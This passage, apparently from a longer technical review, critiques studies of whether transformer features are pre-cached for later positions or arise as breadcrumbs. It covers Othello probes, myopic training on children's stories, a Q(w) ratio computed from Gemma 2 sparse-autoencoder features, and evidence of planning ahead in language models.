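A simpler explanation for useless features is that attention carries information forward whether or not training rewards it. Even random weights do this to some extent. On an untrained network, Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes were wrong only about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for always guessing that a square is empty.

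A small study posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026 explores this idea in trained networks. Its only author, who relied heavily on AI to write the code, trained transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters on seven kinds of sequence. For two of these kinds, mazes and web server logs, the author published predictions before training. The author started with the hypothesis that a network represents a feature only if predicting the next token requires it.

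In the mazes, the next step of a path depends on the current cell and the goal, so the author predicted that the network would not retain the starting cell later on the path. A probe for the starting cell was expected to score at most 0.10 higher on the trained network than on an untrained one, but the difference was 0.152. The author then proposed that attention copies earlier tokens forward by default, and tested this on the server logs. As predicted, the trained network retained the size of the first request in a session, with a difference of 0.168.

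The author also predicted that the network would not represent a running count of large responses, because it cannot copy a count from a single earlier token. Yet the probe scored 0.291 higher on the trained network than on the untrained one. Because the count rises with position, the author controlled for position, which reduced the difference to 0.220. This result is evidence against both the starting hypothesis and copying as a complete explanation.

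The study is weak evidence. The models are tiny, nobody else appears to have repeated the experiments, and the author chose the position control after seeing the results. The author also did not check whether the maze and server-log models predicted valid next steps. The log models had about the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on real sessions as on shuffled ones, so they may have learned little from the order of the requests. The author gives the copying claim a roughly 40 per cent chance of surviving the next serious test.

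Training may also have rewarded the supposedly useless features in some cases. At the first step of a maze, the starting cell is the current cell, so the network must retrieve it, and shared weights could keep retrieving it at later steps. A session with many large responses may well be more likely to produce another, which would make the running count useful for predicting the next token.

Copying Othello moves to a later position in the sequence shows which squares are occupied and, if nobody has passed, who played there, but not which discs have flipped since. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares a linear probe on Li and colleagues' model with a baseline that uses the board as it would be if no disc had ever flipped. The probe recovered 92 per cent of what the flips add to this baseline, so the model must compute the flips. However, this figure is for the whole board and could be lower for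 squares that do not affect the next move.

*MetaOthello* (2026) also provides some evidence that networks do not keep track of a board just because they can. It trained transformers on two versions of Othello with different rules. When a move sequence could belong to either game for a long time, the model tracked both boards. With another pair of rules, the second board would very rarely have been useful, and its representation degraded.

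Integrated influence, as Rofin and colleagues use it, cannot separate copying from learning that reduces a loss. Apart from weight decay, training changes the weights only through the gradient, so any copying beyond what an untrained network does must also come through one of the three routes. Suppose the losses train a head to fetch recent moves, and the head also happens to copy other information. If this training comes from other positions, the measure assigns the extra information to the shared component, just as it would for a feature needed at those positions. The measure also does not subtract what the untrained network already carried, because it credits the components for moving existing information to a new direction as well.

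One useful control would be to start each training game with one of two random tokens unrelated to the moves. The network would never be trained to predict this token, and the token could not help with any later prediction, so any trace of it at position 40 would have gone unrewarded. If probes recovered the token better from the trained network than from an untrained one, its split between the three components would provide a baseline for the useless squares. If the token became harder to recover during training while the useless squares became easier to recover, unrewarded copying would be a poor explanation for those squares.

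## Children's stories: parts of speech and place in the story

In their experiment on language, Rofin and colleagues asked whether a small model needs pre-caching to write coherent text, and which features pre-caching affects. They did not try to sort features into useful and useless ones, because ordinary text has no equivalent of the rules of Othello, which determine which squares the next move depends on. They used TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. Eldan and Li (2023) had shown that models with as few as one million parameters can learn to write coherent English from such stories.

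### The model and its 21 features

The model has four layers, four attention heads per layer and a width of 128. Its layers contain about 0.8 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small's layers. Rofin and colleagues cut a 64-token excerpt from each story, starting at a random point, and trained for 1,000 steps with 1,024 excerpts per step. The training set had 256,000 excerpts, so the model trained on each one four times. They trained ordinary and myopic versions with ten random seeds.

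Twenty of the features concern syntax and take the value 0 or 1. Ten record a token's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The other ten record its dependency tag, or its grammatical role in the sentence, such as subject or object. Rofin and colleagues used the program spaCy to assign the tags and kept the ten most common of each kind.

The remaining feature is the token's place in the original story, from 0 for the first token to 1 for the last. A token's position in the excerpt doesn't determine its place in the story, because an excerpt can begin anywhere. In a 200-token story, the 35th token of an excerpt is at 0.17 if the excerpt starts with the story's first token, and at 0.67 if it starts with the 101st. Each probe also covers only one excerpt position, which is the same for every text and so can't help the probe. The information has to come from the words. An excerpt that opens with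 "Once upon a time" is from the start of a story, and one in which two friends make up after a quarrel is probably from near the end.

### Losses and probe scores

The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 ± 0.10, and the myopic models reached 3.29 ± 0.02. On a geometric average, the myopic models gave the correct token less than half the probability that the ordinary ones did. The gap appeared very early in training and remained until the end.

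Despite this large difference, probes for the syntactic features scored about equally well on both kinds of model. The part-of-speech scores are weak evidence that the myopic models learned much syntax. In a children's story "ball" is nearly always a noun, so a probe can usually identify its part of speech from the token's embedding alone. Dependency tags are a better test, because "dog" can be a subject in one sentence and an object in the next. Scores from an untrained network would show how much of either result required training.

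### Direct and pre-cached influence

Rofin and colleagues then measured integrated influence (each route's total contribution to moving a feature towards its final value) at positions 30 to 39 in the ordinary models. They compared the direct and pre-cached routes with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test ranks the pairs of measurements by how much the two influences differ, then adds up the ranks of the pairs in which direct influence was larger. The table gives this sum as a percentage of the total of all the ranks. A value of 100 would mean that direct influence was larger in every pair, and 50 would mean that neither influence tended to be larger.

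| Feature | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 | layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parts of speech | 59 | 64 | 62 | 75 |
| dependency tags | 66 | 73 | 74 | 87 |
| place in the story | 81 | 20 | 26 | 60 |

We calculated these percentages from the published test statistics, using the numbers of pairs that reproduce the published p-values: 1,100 for parts of speech, 900 for dependency tags and 100 for place in the story. Ten tags of each kind would give 1,000 pairs each, so one dependency tag may have been counted as a part of speech.

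For syntax, direct influence was significantly larger than pre-cached influence in all four layers. For place in the story, direct influence was larger in layer 1, but pre-cached influence was larger in layers 2 and 3. The layer 4 result was borderline, favouring direct influence with a p-value of 0.049.

But the pre-cached component is always zero at layer 4, the last layer, so comparing the two routes there tests only whether direct influence is above zero. It is clearly above zero for syntax and barely above zero for place in the story.

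In the other layers, the comparison is biased towards pre-caching, because the direct component comes from one loss and the pre-cached component comes from all the later ones. At position 35 of a 64-token excerpt, there are 28 later predictions. Direct influence was still larger for syntax, so that result is stronger than it looks from the percentages.

The same imbalance makes the result for place in the story harder to interpret. A story's progress hardly changes from one token to the next, so an estimate of it that helps slightly at position 35 can also help slightly at every later position. Together, those later benefits could easily exceed the benefit at position 35. The feature would then get most of its training signal from later positions and still be useful for predicting the next token. Wu and colleagues would call such a feature a breadcrumb, so a large pre-cached influence does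 not rule out their breadcrumbs hypothesis.

Pre-caching became more important relative to direct learning between layers 1 and 2. We would expect the opposite from the definition alone, because fewer layers can read the stream after layer 2 than after layer 1. A possible reason is that layer 1 can do little more than register words such as "once", which later positions can just as well look up directly. An estimate that combines many such clues takes more layers to compute, so later positions gain more by reading it from a position that already has it.

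The syntactic features also serve as a partial control. For these features, the order of the two routes was reversed in the same layers of the same models, so the result for place in the story does not simply reflect how those layers developed as a whole.

The p-values of about 10^−7 for layer 2 and 10^−5 for layer 3 overstate the certainty, because the 100 pairs come from only ten models, each measured at ten neighbouring positions where the feature has almost the same value. If each model contributed one average, the smallest possible p-value would be 1 in 1,024, which would still be good evidence if all ten models agreed.

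### When pre-caching begins to act

Rofin and colleagues also plotted how both influences on the feature for place in the story changed during training. Pre-caching began to affect this feature only partway through, in what they describe as a transition. They take this as a hint that a circuit involving the feature was developing.

We should expect the pre-cached component to start late, because it stays near zero until later positions read the feature. The model may therefore have first formed a rough estimate of place in the story through the other two routes, then begun to read that estimate from earlier positions. It would have received a training signal to improve the estimate for later use only after that.

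The curves alone can't confirm this order of events. A researcher could test it by removing the feature at one position in two checkpoints, one from before the transition and one from after. If a circuit formed in between, the removal should harm predictions at later positions much more in the second checkpoint. A researcher could also check whether the transition came at the same step in all ten runs. If it didn't, some ordinary models had less time to benefit from it, which might explain why their losses vary five times as much as those of the myopic models.

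### Does coherent text need pre-caching?

Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching but syntax does not. The loss gap shows that myopic training made predictions much worse, but not which features the myopic models lacked. Much of the gap could come from repeated words, such as the names of characters. Often failing to retrieve a name is a problem with copying, which is different from losing track of the plot. Measuring the gap separately for repeated names, other repeated words and words new to the excerpt would narrow down the cause.

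The claim about syntax is also broader than the evidence for it. The probes recover the tag of the word the model has just read. A model can encode that "dog" is the subject of a sentence and still produce an ungrammatical continuation. The most common tags leave out features that depend on words further back, such as whether a quotation is still open. The results fit better with Rofin and colleagues' more cautious wording that models can learn "simple syntax" without pre-caching.

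The positive finding is based on one feature, place in the story. It is the only continuous feature of the 21 and the only one that describes the text as a whole, so the experiment cannot show which of these properties matters. Adding yes-or-no features about the story, such as whether the main character has appeared yet, would help separate them.

Rofin and colleagues infer coherence from the loss, which averages over every token, including those that matter only for grammar. Eldan and Li measured coherence more directly by scoring the stories their models wrote. One model with 12 layers and a width of 64 had a loss of 2.02 and scored 6.19 for grammar, 4.75 for consistency and 4.39 for plot. Scoring stories from the ordinary and myopic models in the same way would test Rofin and colleagues' conclusion. If it is right, the myopic models should score much lower than the ordinary ones on consistency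 and about the same on grammar.

Both kinds of model would need training on longer excerpts first, because 64 tokens are too few to learn how to keep a whole story consistent. The ordinary models may not be very coherent either. Their loss of 2.53 is well above 2.02, although the two numbers are only roughly comparable because the training data and excerpt lengths differ.

### A gap six times larger than in GPT-2

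The myopia gap of 0.76 is surprisingly large compared with the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2 small. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect except text length.

| | children's stories | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary loss | 2.53 | 3.28 |
| myopic loss | 3.29 | 3.40 |
| gap | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| layers and width | 4 and 128 | 12 and 768 |
| training text | 256,000 excerpts, four times each | 4.6 million passages, once each |
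| training steps | 1,000 | about 9,000 |
| gradient cut | after the key and value matrices | before them |

Wu and colleagues found that the gap shrinks as the Pythia models get smaller. If that trend continued down to very small models, the children's-story model should have the smaller gap. It has the larger one, so something else must outweigh the effect of size.

Depth is one possible explanation. If earlier positions have not prepared a feature, a later position has to compute it from simpler information, and a four-layer model has fewer steps for this than a deeper one. A shallow model may therefore depend more on prepared features than a deep one, even if the gap grows with size among larger models. Monea and colleagues, who gave prediction and storage separate vectors, do not settle how the conflict between these roles depends on capacity, depth and data. Their results cannot separate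 the effects of depth and width, because their models increase both together, from 8 layers of width 512 to 48 layers of width 1,600.

The data could also matter, because children's stories return to the same few characters and objects, so earlier words may help prediction more than they do in the MS MARCO passages used for GPT-2. Wu and colleagues could judge the size of their gap by comparing it with the loss of a model that had no access to earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues report no such baseline, so we can't tell what fraction of the benefit of context their myopic models lost.

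The gap after 1,000 steps may also arise partly because myopic training is slower, rather than because it leads to a worse model in the end. Continuing both kinds of run until their losses level off would show how much of the gap remains.

The gradient cut is probably the most important difference to test first, because the stricter version can raise the myopic loss without affecting pre-caching. For example, if a story mentions Lily and a later position has to predict her name again, the stricter cut prevents the loss at the later position from training the key and value that the attention head reads from the earlier mention. The head may then retrieve the name less reliably, even if the earlier position stored all the necessary information.

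This test requires only retraining the ten myopic models with the looser cut, since the cut does not affect ordinary training. If their loss fell from 3.29 to about 2.65, the gap would match the one in GPT-2, and the stricter cut would account for most of the difference. If it stayed near 3.29, the other candidates would have to explain the difference.

Separating all four causes would take a larger experiment that tests each cut at two depths on both datasets. The models should have the same width and tokenizer, since loss per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. This design needs eight myopic models and four ordinary ones for each random seed. Recording each model's loss until it levels off would show the effect of training length without further runs. The experiment would also show whether the causes interact, for example if the stricter cut harms a four-layer model far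 more than a twelve-layer one.

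## Gemma 2: estimating the routes without retraining

Measuring integrated influence requires training a model twice, which is practical for a small Othello network but not for a large language model. *Gemma 2* (2024), a report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes a family of models. The smallest, Gemma 2 2B, has 2.6 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 2 trillion tokens with 512 specialised chips. Replaying that run would also require the original starting weights and training data.

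Rofin and colleagues therefore used only the finished Gemma 2 2B. They removed one feature at one position and measured how much the predictions changed at that position and at later ones. Under several assumptions, the change at later positions divided by the change at the same position approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A linear probe needs labelled examples of one chosen property. To study thousands of features without labels, Rofin and colleagues took them from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild the residual stream from a few directions at a time. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Each one turns a stream vector r into a list of activations f, and turns that list back into an approximation r̂:

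f = σ(W_enc · r + b_enc)

r̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction w of length one, so r̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector. The function σ sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature. Training minimises

|r − r̂|² + λ · (number of non-zero activations),

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active on each token.

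The SAE in this experiment has 16,384 features, about seven times the stream's 2,304 dimensions. It reads the stream after layer 15, which is the sixteenth of 26 layers because Lieberum and colleagues count from zero. In our notation, the stream there is r(i,16). The ten remaining layers can carry a feature to later positions.

An SAE feature is not always the best direction for a property people care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, several of whom worked on Gemma Scope, found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. But surveying a whole layer with probes would require a list of properties to look for, which an SAE doesn't need.

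### The ratio Q(w)

To compare predictions with and without a feature, Rofin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the unchanged model gives token v the probability P(v) and the changed model gives it P′(v), the divergence is

D = Σ_v P(v) · log(P(v) / P′(v)).

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each. Changing these to 0.6 and 0.4 produces a divergence of 0.020, and changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 produces 0.005. Halving the change quarters the divergence, which matters in the derivation below.

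Let d_j be the divergence at position j after removing feature w at position i. Then

Q(w) = (d_{i+1} + d_{i+2} + …) / d_i.

The denominator is the change in the prediction of the next token, and the numerator is the sum of the changes in the predictions after it. A feature with a Q of 0.5 affects the next token's prediction twice as much as all the later ones together. If a feature affected ten later predictions each as much as the next token's, its Q would be 10.

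### From influence to Q(w)

The derivation compares the finished model with a copy in which r(i,k) differs by s · w, where s is a number and w has length one. The feature mismatch at the changed model has the gradient s · Jᵀw, where J is again the derivative of r(i,k) with respect to the weights. Both components have the form Jᵀg, as before, where g is the derivative of the immediate loss (g_direct) or of the later losses (g_pre) with respect to r(i,k). The influence of either component is therefore

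s · wᵀ · JJᵀ · g,

and because s cancels,

pre-cached influence / direct influence = (wᵀ · JJᵀ · g_pre) / (wᵀ · JJᵀ · g_direct).

The published proof then moves JJᵀ out of both products as if it were an ordinary number. This step holds if w is an eigenvector of JJᵀ, meaning JJᵀw is a scalar multiple of w. The scalar then cancels, leaving wᵀg_pre / wᵀg_direct.

JJᵀ describes how training moves the stream, since a small SGD step on a component changes r(i,k) by about −η · JJᵀg. If w is an eigenvector, only the part of g that lies along w moves the feature. Otherwise, a loss that calls for a change in some other direction can move the feature too, because the same weights affect both directions. For example, take a stream with two entries, with w = (1, 0) and

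JJᵀ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1], g_direct = (0.2, 0), g_pre = (0.2, 0.8).

The simplified ratio is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, but the true ratio is (0.2 + 0.5 · 0.8) / 0.2 = 3, because most of the pre-cached influence comes through the second entry.

Most of the SAE's features cannot meet the eigenvector condition exactly. A symmetric matrix with 2,304 rows has only 2,304 eigenvector directions, all at right angles to one another, unless some eigenvalues coincide. The SAE has 16,384 directions, and JJᵀ varies from text to text. The condition might still hold approximately, and checking it doesn't require retraining. One backward pass gives Jᵀw, and one forward derivative pass turns that into JJᵀw. Its inner products with g_pre and g_direct at the changed model give the true ratio, which a researcher could compare with Q(w) for a few hundred features.

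### Perfect predictions and small changes

The last step replaces wᵀg with a KL divergence. Suppose the finished model gives every token its true probability. Then no change to the stream can lower the expected loss at any position, so for small s each loss rises by ½ · c · s² for some constant c. The slope along w is c · s, which is twice the rise divided by s. The factor 2/s is the same for the immediate loss and the later ones, so the ratio of slopes equals the ratio of rises. Under the same assumption, the expected rise in loss is exactly the KL divergence, and the ratio of rises is Q(w).

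When the predictions are not perfect, Q can differ from the true ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. In the example with two positions and a single weight, the finished weight of 0.95 is a compromise that leaves an error at both positions. We treat each prediction as the mean of a normal distribution with variance one, which matches the squared-error loss. Removing part of r1 moves both predictions by the same amount, so Q is 1 however much we remove. But the true ratio is 2.2 if we remove all of r1, and −0.36 if we remove 1 per cent of it. The ratio is negative in the second case because lowering r1 still reduces the loss at position 1, so the direct component pushes against the feature. Q(w) cannot show this conflict because KL divergences are never negative, so Q(w) cannot be either.

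*Gemma 2* reports that the 2B model was trained by distillation. Instead of learning only from the actual next tokens, it learned to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to every possible next token. The loss at each position still concerns only that position's next token, so the three routes remain the same. However, a perfect fit now means matching the larger model at every position, which a model of this size is unlikely to do.

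The assumption that the change is small is also doubtful, because Rofin and colleagues removed each feature where it was most active, which made the change largest. Removing only a tenth of the activation would show whether Q depends on the size of the change.

### The finished model and its history

Even if every assumption held, Q(w) would only estimate which of two routes would do more to restore the feature if it were removed from the finished model and training resumed. Q could be high even for a feature that the pre-cached component did little to form. For example, direct learning may have built the feature early in training, and later positions may have started to read it only near the end.

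Q(w) also does not measure the shared component, which made the largest estimated contribution to both useful and useless squares in Othello. A feature with a Q of 100 may have formed almost entirely through shared weights. If the finished model never uses a feature, removing it changes nothing, so it has no meaningful Q. This may be true of the opening letter at position 20 in the coin-flip example. The method therefore misses some of the features whose presence is hardest to explain by their function.

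Like the pre-cached component, Q(w) depends on the layer. Removing a feature after layer 15 does not undo earlier reads, so features that the model computes and passes on early could have a low Q there. Gemma Scope covers all 26 layers, so the measurement can be repeated at the others. *Gemma Scope 2* provides similar tools for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, which would allow a comparison across sizes.

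### How Rofin and colleagues measured it

The texts came from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE features with example texts and machine-written descriptions. For each feature, Rofin and colleagues chose texts in which it was highly active and discarded those that were too similar. They removed the feature at the token where it peaked and measured the effect on only the next ten tokens. In code, where a bracket may close dozens of tokens after it opens, this limit could miss much of the pre-caching.

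They averaged Q across the texts for each feature. They then dropped the 1,819 features whose removal had a total effect of less than 0.05 on the predictions, leaving 14,565.

In their main text, Rofin and colleagues describe removing a feature as subtracting the stream's projection onto w. In the appendix, they instead set the feature's activation to zero, decode the remaining activations, and replace the whole stream vector with the result. This second procedure also introduces the SAE's reconstruction error. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that even small errors in reconstructing the residual stream can considerably affect the model's loss. If Rofin and colleagues compared the result with the untouched model, this error could account for most of a weak feature's measured effect. Adding the error r − r̂ back after removing the feature would avoid this.

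The error may also differ between kinds of text. Among the text collections Lieberum and colleagues tested, replacing the stream with its reconstruction raised the loss least on mathematics. Such an artefact could therefore affect features of formal text differently from other features.

### Formal features at both extremes

Rofin and colleagues found that most of the features with the highest and lowest values of Q concerned programming or the formal structure of text.

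| Q(w) | what the feature responds to, according to its description |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets |
| 0.006 | annotations and metadata in code |
| 0.011 | the article "An" |
| 0.330 | assembly attributes in programming |
| 0.663 | poverty and marginalised communities |
| 1,853.5 | software permissions and licensing terms |
| 3,308.5 | code structure and control flow |
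| 13,710.8 | class and method definitions in code |

Some of these values are easy to understand. "An" requires the next word to begin with a vowel sound, but it matters much less for the words after that. A class definition affects the form of many lines below it.

To test the pattern on all 14,565 features, Rofin and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano judge from each description whether the feature related to code, programming languages or mathematics, and separately whether it related to syntax or text structure. They counted a feature as formal if either answer was yes. They then fitted a log-normal distribution to Q in each group, meaning that the logarithm of Q follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm was 1.63 ± 0.03 for formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the others. Under these fits, about two thirds of the formal features lie within a factor of 5.1 of their median,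 and about two thirds of the others within a factor of 3.4 of theirs.

Rofin and colleagues found a wider spread among formal features rather than a higher average. They suggest that tasks such as parsing code need pre-caching because the model has to imitate a formal computing device. The finding fits just as well with the claim that formal features are unusually direct, since they are common at the low end too. Comparing the two groups' medians, rather than their arithmetic means, would help show which route matters more for formal features, because a wider log-normal distribution has a higher mean even when the median is the same. With these two spreads and equal medians, the mean for formal features would be 77 per cent higher.

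The formal group is also very broad. If the confidence intervals come from the standard formula, their widths imply that each group has several thousand features. The question about syntax may well have added features for articles and pronouns, which have little to do with formal reasoning. The labels also depend on feature descriptions written by another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Random labelling errors would make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference could be larger than the measured one. Systematic errors could make the measured difference either too large or too small.

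### When the next-token effect is close to zero

A feature can have a very high Q even if its effect on later predictions is small. Suppose removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.0001 and the later ones by 0.06 in total. Its Q is 600, and it passes the filter because its total effect is above 0.05. A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.5 and the later ones by 2 has a Q of only 4, though it affects later predictions about 33 times as much.

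Averaging the ratios across texts makes this worse. Suppose a feature changes the next prediction by 1 and the later ones by 0.5 in each of nine texts, and by 0.0001 and 0.06 in a tenth. The average of the ten ratios is about 60, so the feature appears to be strongly pre-cached. Adding up the changes across the texts before dividing gives 0.51, which better describes what the feature usually does.

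The low end is more reliable, because an average can be close to zero only if the ratio is low in every text. The fitted distribution also suggests that the two ends differ. If the median for formal features is 0.5, which lies in the range from which Rofin and colleagues drew their typical examples, the lowest value, 0.002, is 3.4 standard deviations below the median on the logarithmic scale. About one value in 3,000 would fall that low, so finding one among several thousand features is unsurprising. The highest value is 6.3 standard deviations above the median, and fewer than one value in a billion would fall that high. Something other than ordinary variation between features probably produced it, most likely a denominator close to zero.

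Formal text may often produce such denominators because its next token is often almost certain. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the likeliest token's score by 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The KL divergence is 0.12 if the token's original probability was 0.5, but 0.0007, roughly 170 times smaller, if it was 0.999. The same change in scores can therefore produce a much higher Q when the next token is nearly certain and later ones are not, and a much lower Q in the reverse case. Program code and standard licence texts contain many such contrasts, which could widen the spread in both directions without any difference in how the features formed.

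The design cannot rule this out, because Rofin and colleagues measured each feature on the texts that activated it most. They tested features for code on code and features for poverty mostly on prose, so the two groups differ in both text and features. Removing random directions of the same size at the same tokens would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the features. If the random directions also had a wider spread of Q on formal text, the predictability of the text would explain at least part of the result.

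### Steering the model with these features

Rofin and colleagues also tested the link between Q and content without using the descriptions. They steered the model by adding a feature's direction, multiplied by 10, to the stream at every position while the model generated text. For each feature, they sampled 64 texts of 20 tokens without a prompt. They used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify each text as code or not, and counted the punctuation characters.

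Features with a high Q led to more code and punctuation than average, but features with a low Q did not, even though many of their descriptions mention code. Some low-Q features may respond to code without determining what kind of text follows. A feature that mainly affects the choice of one next token is unlikely to turn a whole passage into code.

Rofin and colleagues then compared the spread of Q between features that produced more code than the median feature and features that produced less.

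| Features grouped by | spread above the median | spread below the median |
|---|---|---|
| amount of code generated | 1.479 ± 0.030 | 1.428 ± 0.020 |
| amount of punctuation generated | 1.519 ± 0.025 | 1.351 ± 0.022 |

Both differences are in the expected direction but much smaller than the difference of 0.40 between the groups based on descriptions. For code, the difference is 0.05, and the confidence intervals almost touch. The difference may be small partly because splitting at the median puts half of all features in the upper group, even if only a few of them reliably produce code.

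The same multiplier of 10 is also a stronger push for some features than for others. It is slight for a feature whose activation often reaches 100, but far beyond the usual range for one that peaks at 2. Too strong a push can disrupt the text whatever the feature represents, and disrupted text may contain more punctuation. Scaling the push to each feature's usual activation and comparing the results with steering in random directions would show how much of the effect comes from what the feature represents.

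## Whether features stored for later positions explain prediction several tokens ahead

A transformer's hidden state at one position often contains information about tokens well beyond the next one. In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues decoded later tokens of ordinary text from a single hidden state, and Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found evidence of learned look-ahead in a network trained to play chess. Wu and colleagues proposed one possible explanation for this, pre-caching, in which the model stores features for use at later positions. Rofin and colleagues tested this explanation on Gemma 2 2B using Q(w), the ratio of a feature's effect on later predictions to its effect on the next one.

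### Decoding, storing and planning

Showing that a researcher can decode later tokens from a position is different from showing that the model computed something there for later positions to use (pre-caching), and neither is the same as showing that the model plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two causal conditions. The model must have a representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a lead-up that suits the word (backward planning).

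Decoding later tokens from a model's activations is, on its own, weak evidence of pre-caching or planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its later tokens even though the task requires no planning. A model can also pre-cache without planning. Given "The capital of Texas", it may retrieve "Austin" at the word "Texas" and use it two tokens later. But it can write "is" without having retrieved the answer, so "Austin" doesn't influence the word before it.

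Planning doesn't require pre-caching either. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an", because the word after it will be "accountant". A representation of "accountant" at "is" therefore helps predict the next token, "an", and the loss on that token alone could train the model to form the representation.

Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for predicting the words that lead up to a later word only through the loss on those lead-up words. The training text supplies each token regardless of what the model predicted, so only the loss on "an", not the loss on "accountant", can reward the model for choosing "an". In verse, a poet with a rhyme in mind writes words that lead up to it, so a model that guesses the rhyme can predict those words better. The loss on later tokens can still reward storing the rhyme,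 but not choosing words that make it fit. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own choices.

### The look-ahead test

For each distance t up to five, Rofin and colleagues trained a matrix M on text from the Pile to predict a later token from Gemma's residual stream:

scores for token i+t+1 = final map(M · r(i,16)).

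They kept Gemma's own final map fixed. With t = 1, the matrix predicts the token after the next one.

They then used a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular input directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. For each feature, they computed the cosine of the angle between its direction and the subspace spanned by the top m directions. The cosine is 1 if the feature's direction lies entirely within the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream, a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.2 with the subspace spanned by the top 100 directions.

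Rofin and colleagues found a negative rank correlation between Q and the cosine at all five distances, so features with a high Q tended to lie farther from the main directions. They should lie closer if look-ahead came mainly from pre-cached features. Rofin and colleagues conclude that pre-cached features contribute less to look-ahead than direct ones. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, that later positions benefit from features that earlier positions computed to predict their own next token.

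### What the negative correlation can support

The result counts against the idea that pre-cached features supply most of the information about later tokens that a linear map can extract. It is weaker evidence for breadcrumbs. A feature is a breadcrumb only if later positions use it, so removing one should change later predictions as well as the next one. Removing a feature with a Q of 0.01 changes later predictions very little compared with the next one. Such a feature may still help a linear map predict later tokens, even though the model makes little use of it at later positions.

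Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how much a feature contributes to the map's predictions, because it ignores how often and how strongly the feature is active. Rofin and colleagues used the autoencoder's encoder directions, but the decoder directions would be more relevant because they determine what each feature adds to the stream. A more direct test would remove each feature from the stream and measure how much worse the map's predictions become.

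The test also needs a baseline for the next token. All the maps feed into Gemma's final map, so features that strongly affect the next token might align well with any map of this kind. Training one more matrix with t = 0 would check this. If its correlation with Q were just as negative, the result would have little to do with look-ahead.

A pre-cached feature can help with later predictions without identifying any particular later token. A count of open brackets helps the model close them correctly, but it does not determine which token comes three places later. In Wu and colleagues' sum-of-sines task, the model stores each sine purely for later use, but one sine explains at most a tenth of the variance in any single later output because each output is the sum of ten sines. Judging either feature by how well a map from one position predicts one token would therefore underestimate its usefulness.

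Noise in Q is less likely to explain the result. Rank correlation limits the effect of extreme values, and random errors would usually pull a correlation towards zero rather than make it negative. A systematic difference between kinds of text could still contribute to it. Many features with the highest Q concern code, and a map trained on mixed text would probably give them little weight if code is rare in its training data. Fitting separate maps to code and prose would test this.

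For the same reason, rare planning would hardly affect the map. Suppose a feature identifies a later word at one position in 10,000, and using it would lower the map's loss there by 5. The average loss would fall by only 0.0005.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that the choice of text can matter a lot. They trained linear probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text from the Pile. Eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from token frequencies at any layer of three models. On rhyming couplets, probes at the line break predicted the final word of the second line much better, although it was also about eight tokens away on average. Rhyme words come from a narrower set than ordinary tokens, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but an average over ordinary text could miss an effect like the one in couplets.

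Finally, Q can classify a planning feature as direct, because Rofin and colleagues measured it on fixed texts. Removing a feature for "accountant" before "an" could change the prediction of "an" a lot, but "an" would stay in the text. The model could then compute "accountant" again at the next position from the rest of the sentence. The feature would have a low Q, even if removing it while the model was generating text would have changed the whole phrase. The negative correlation therefore does not support Rofin and colleagues' further claim that look-ahead does not come from implicit planning.

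### Causal tests of planning

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. They could also make the line end in "green", which does not rhyme. These results meet both conditions for planning, but Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that the evidence comes from a few examples in a closed model, so outsiders cannot check it.

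In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Rofin and colleagues studied the base version. The instruction-tuned model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met the paper's criteria for planning, and the features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised the rhyme.

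The model showed signs of planning when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature that promoted the token "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared.

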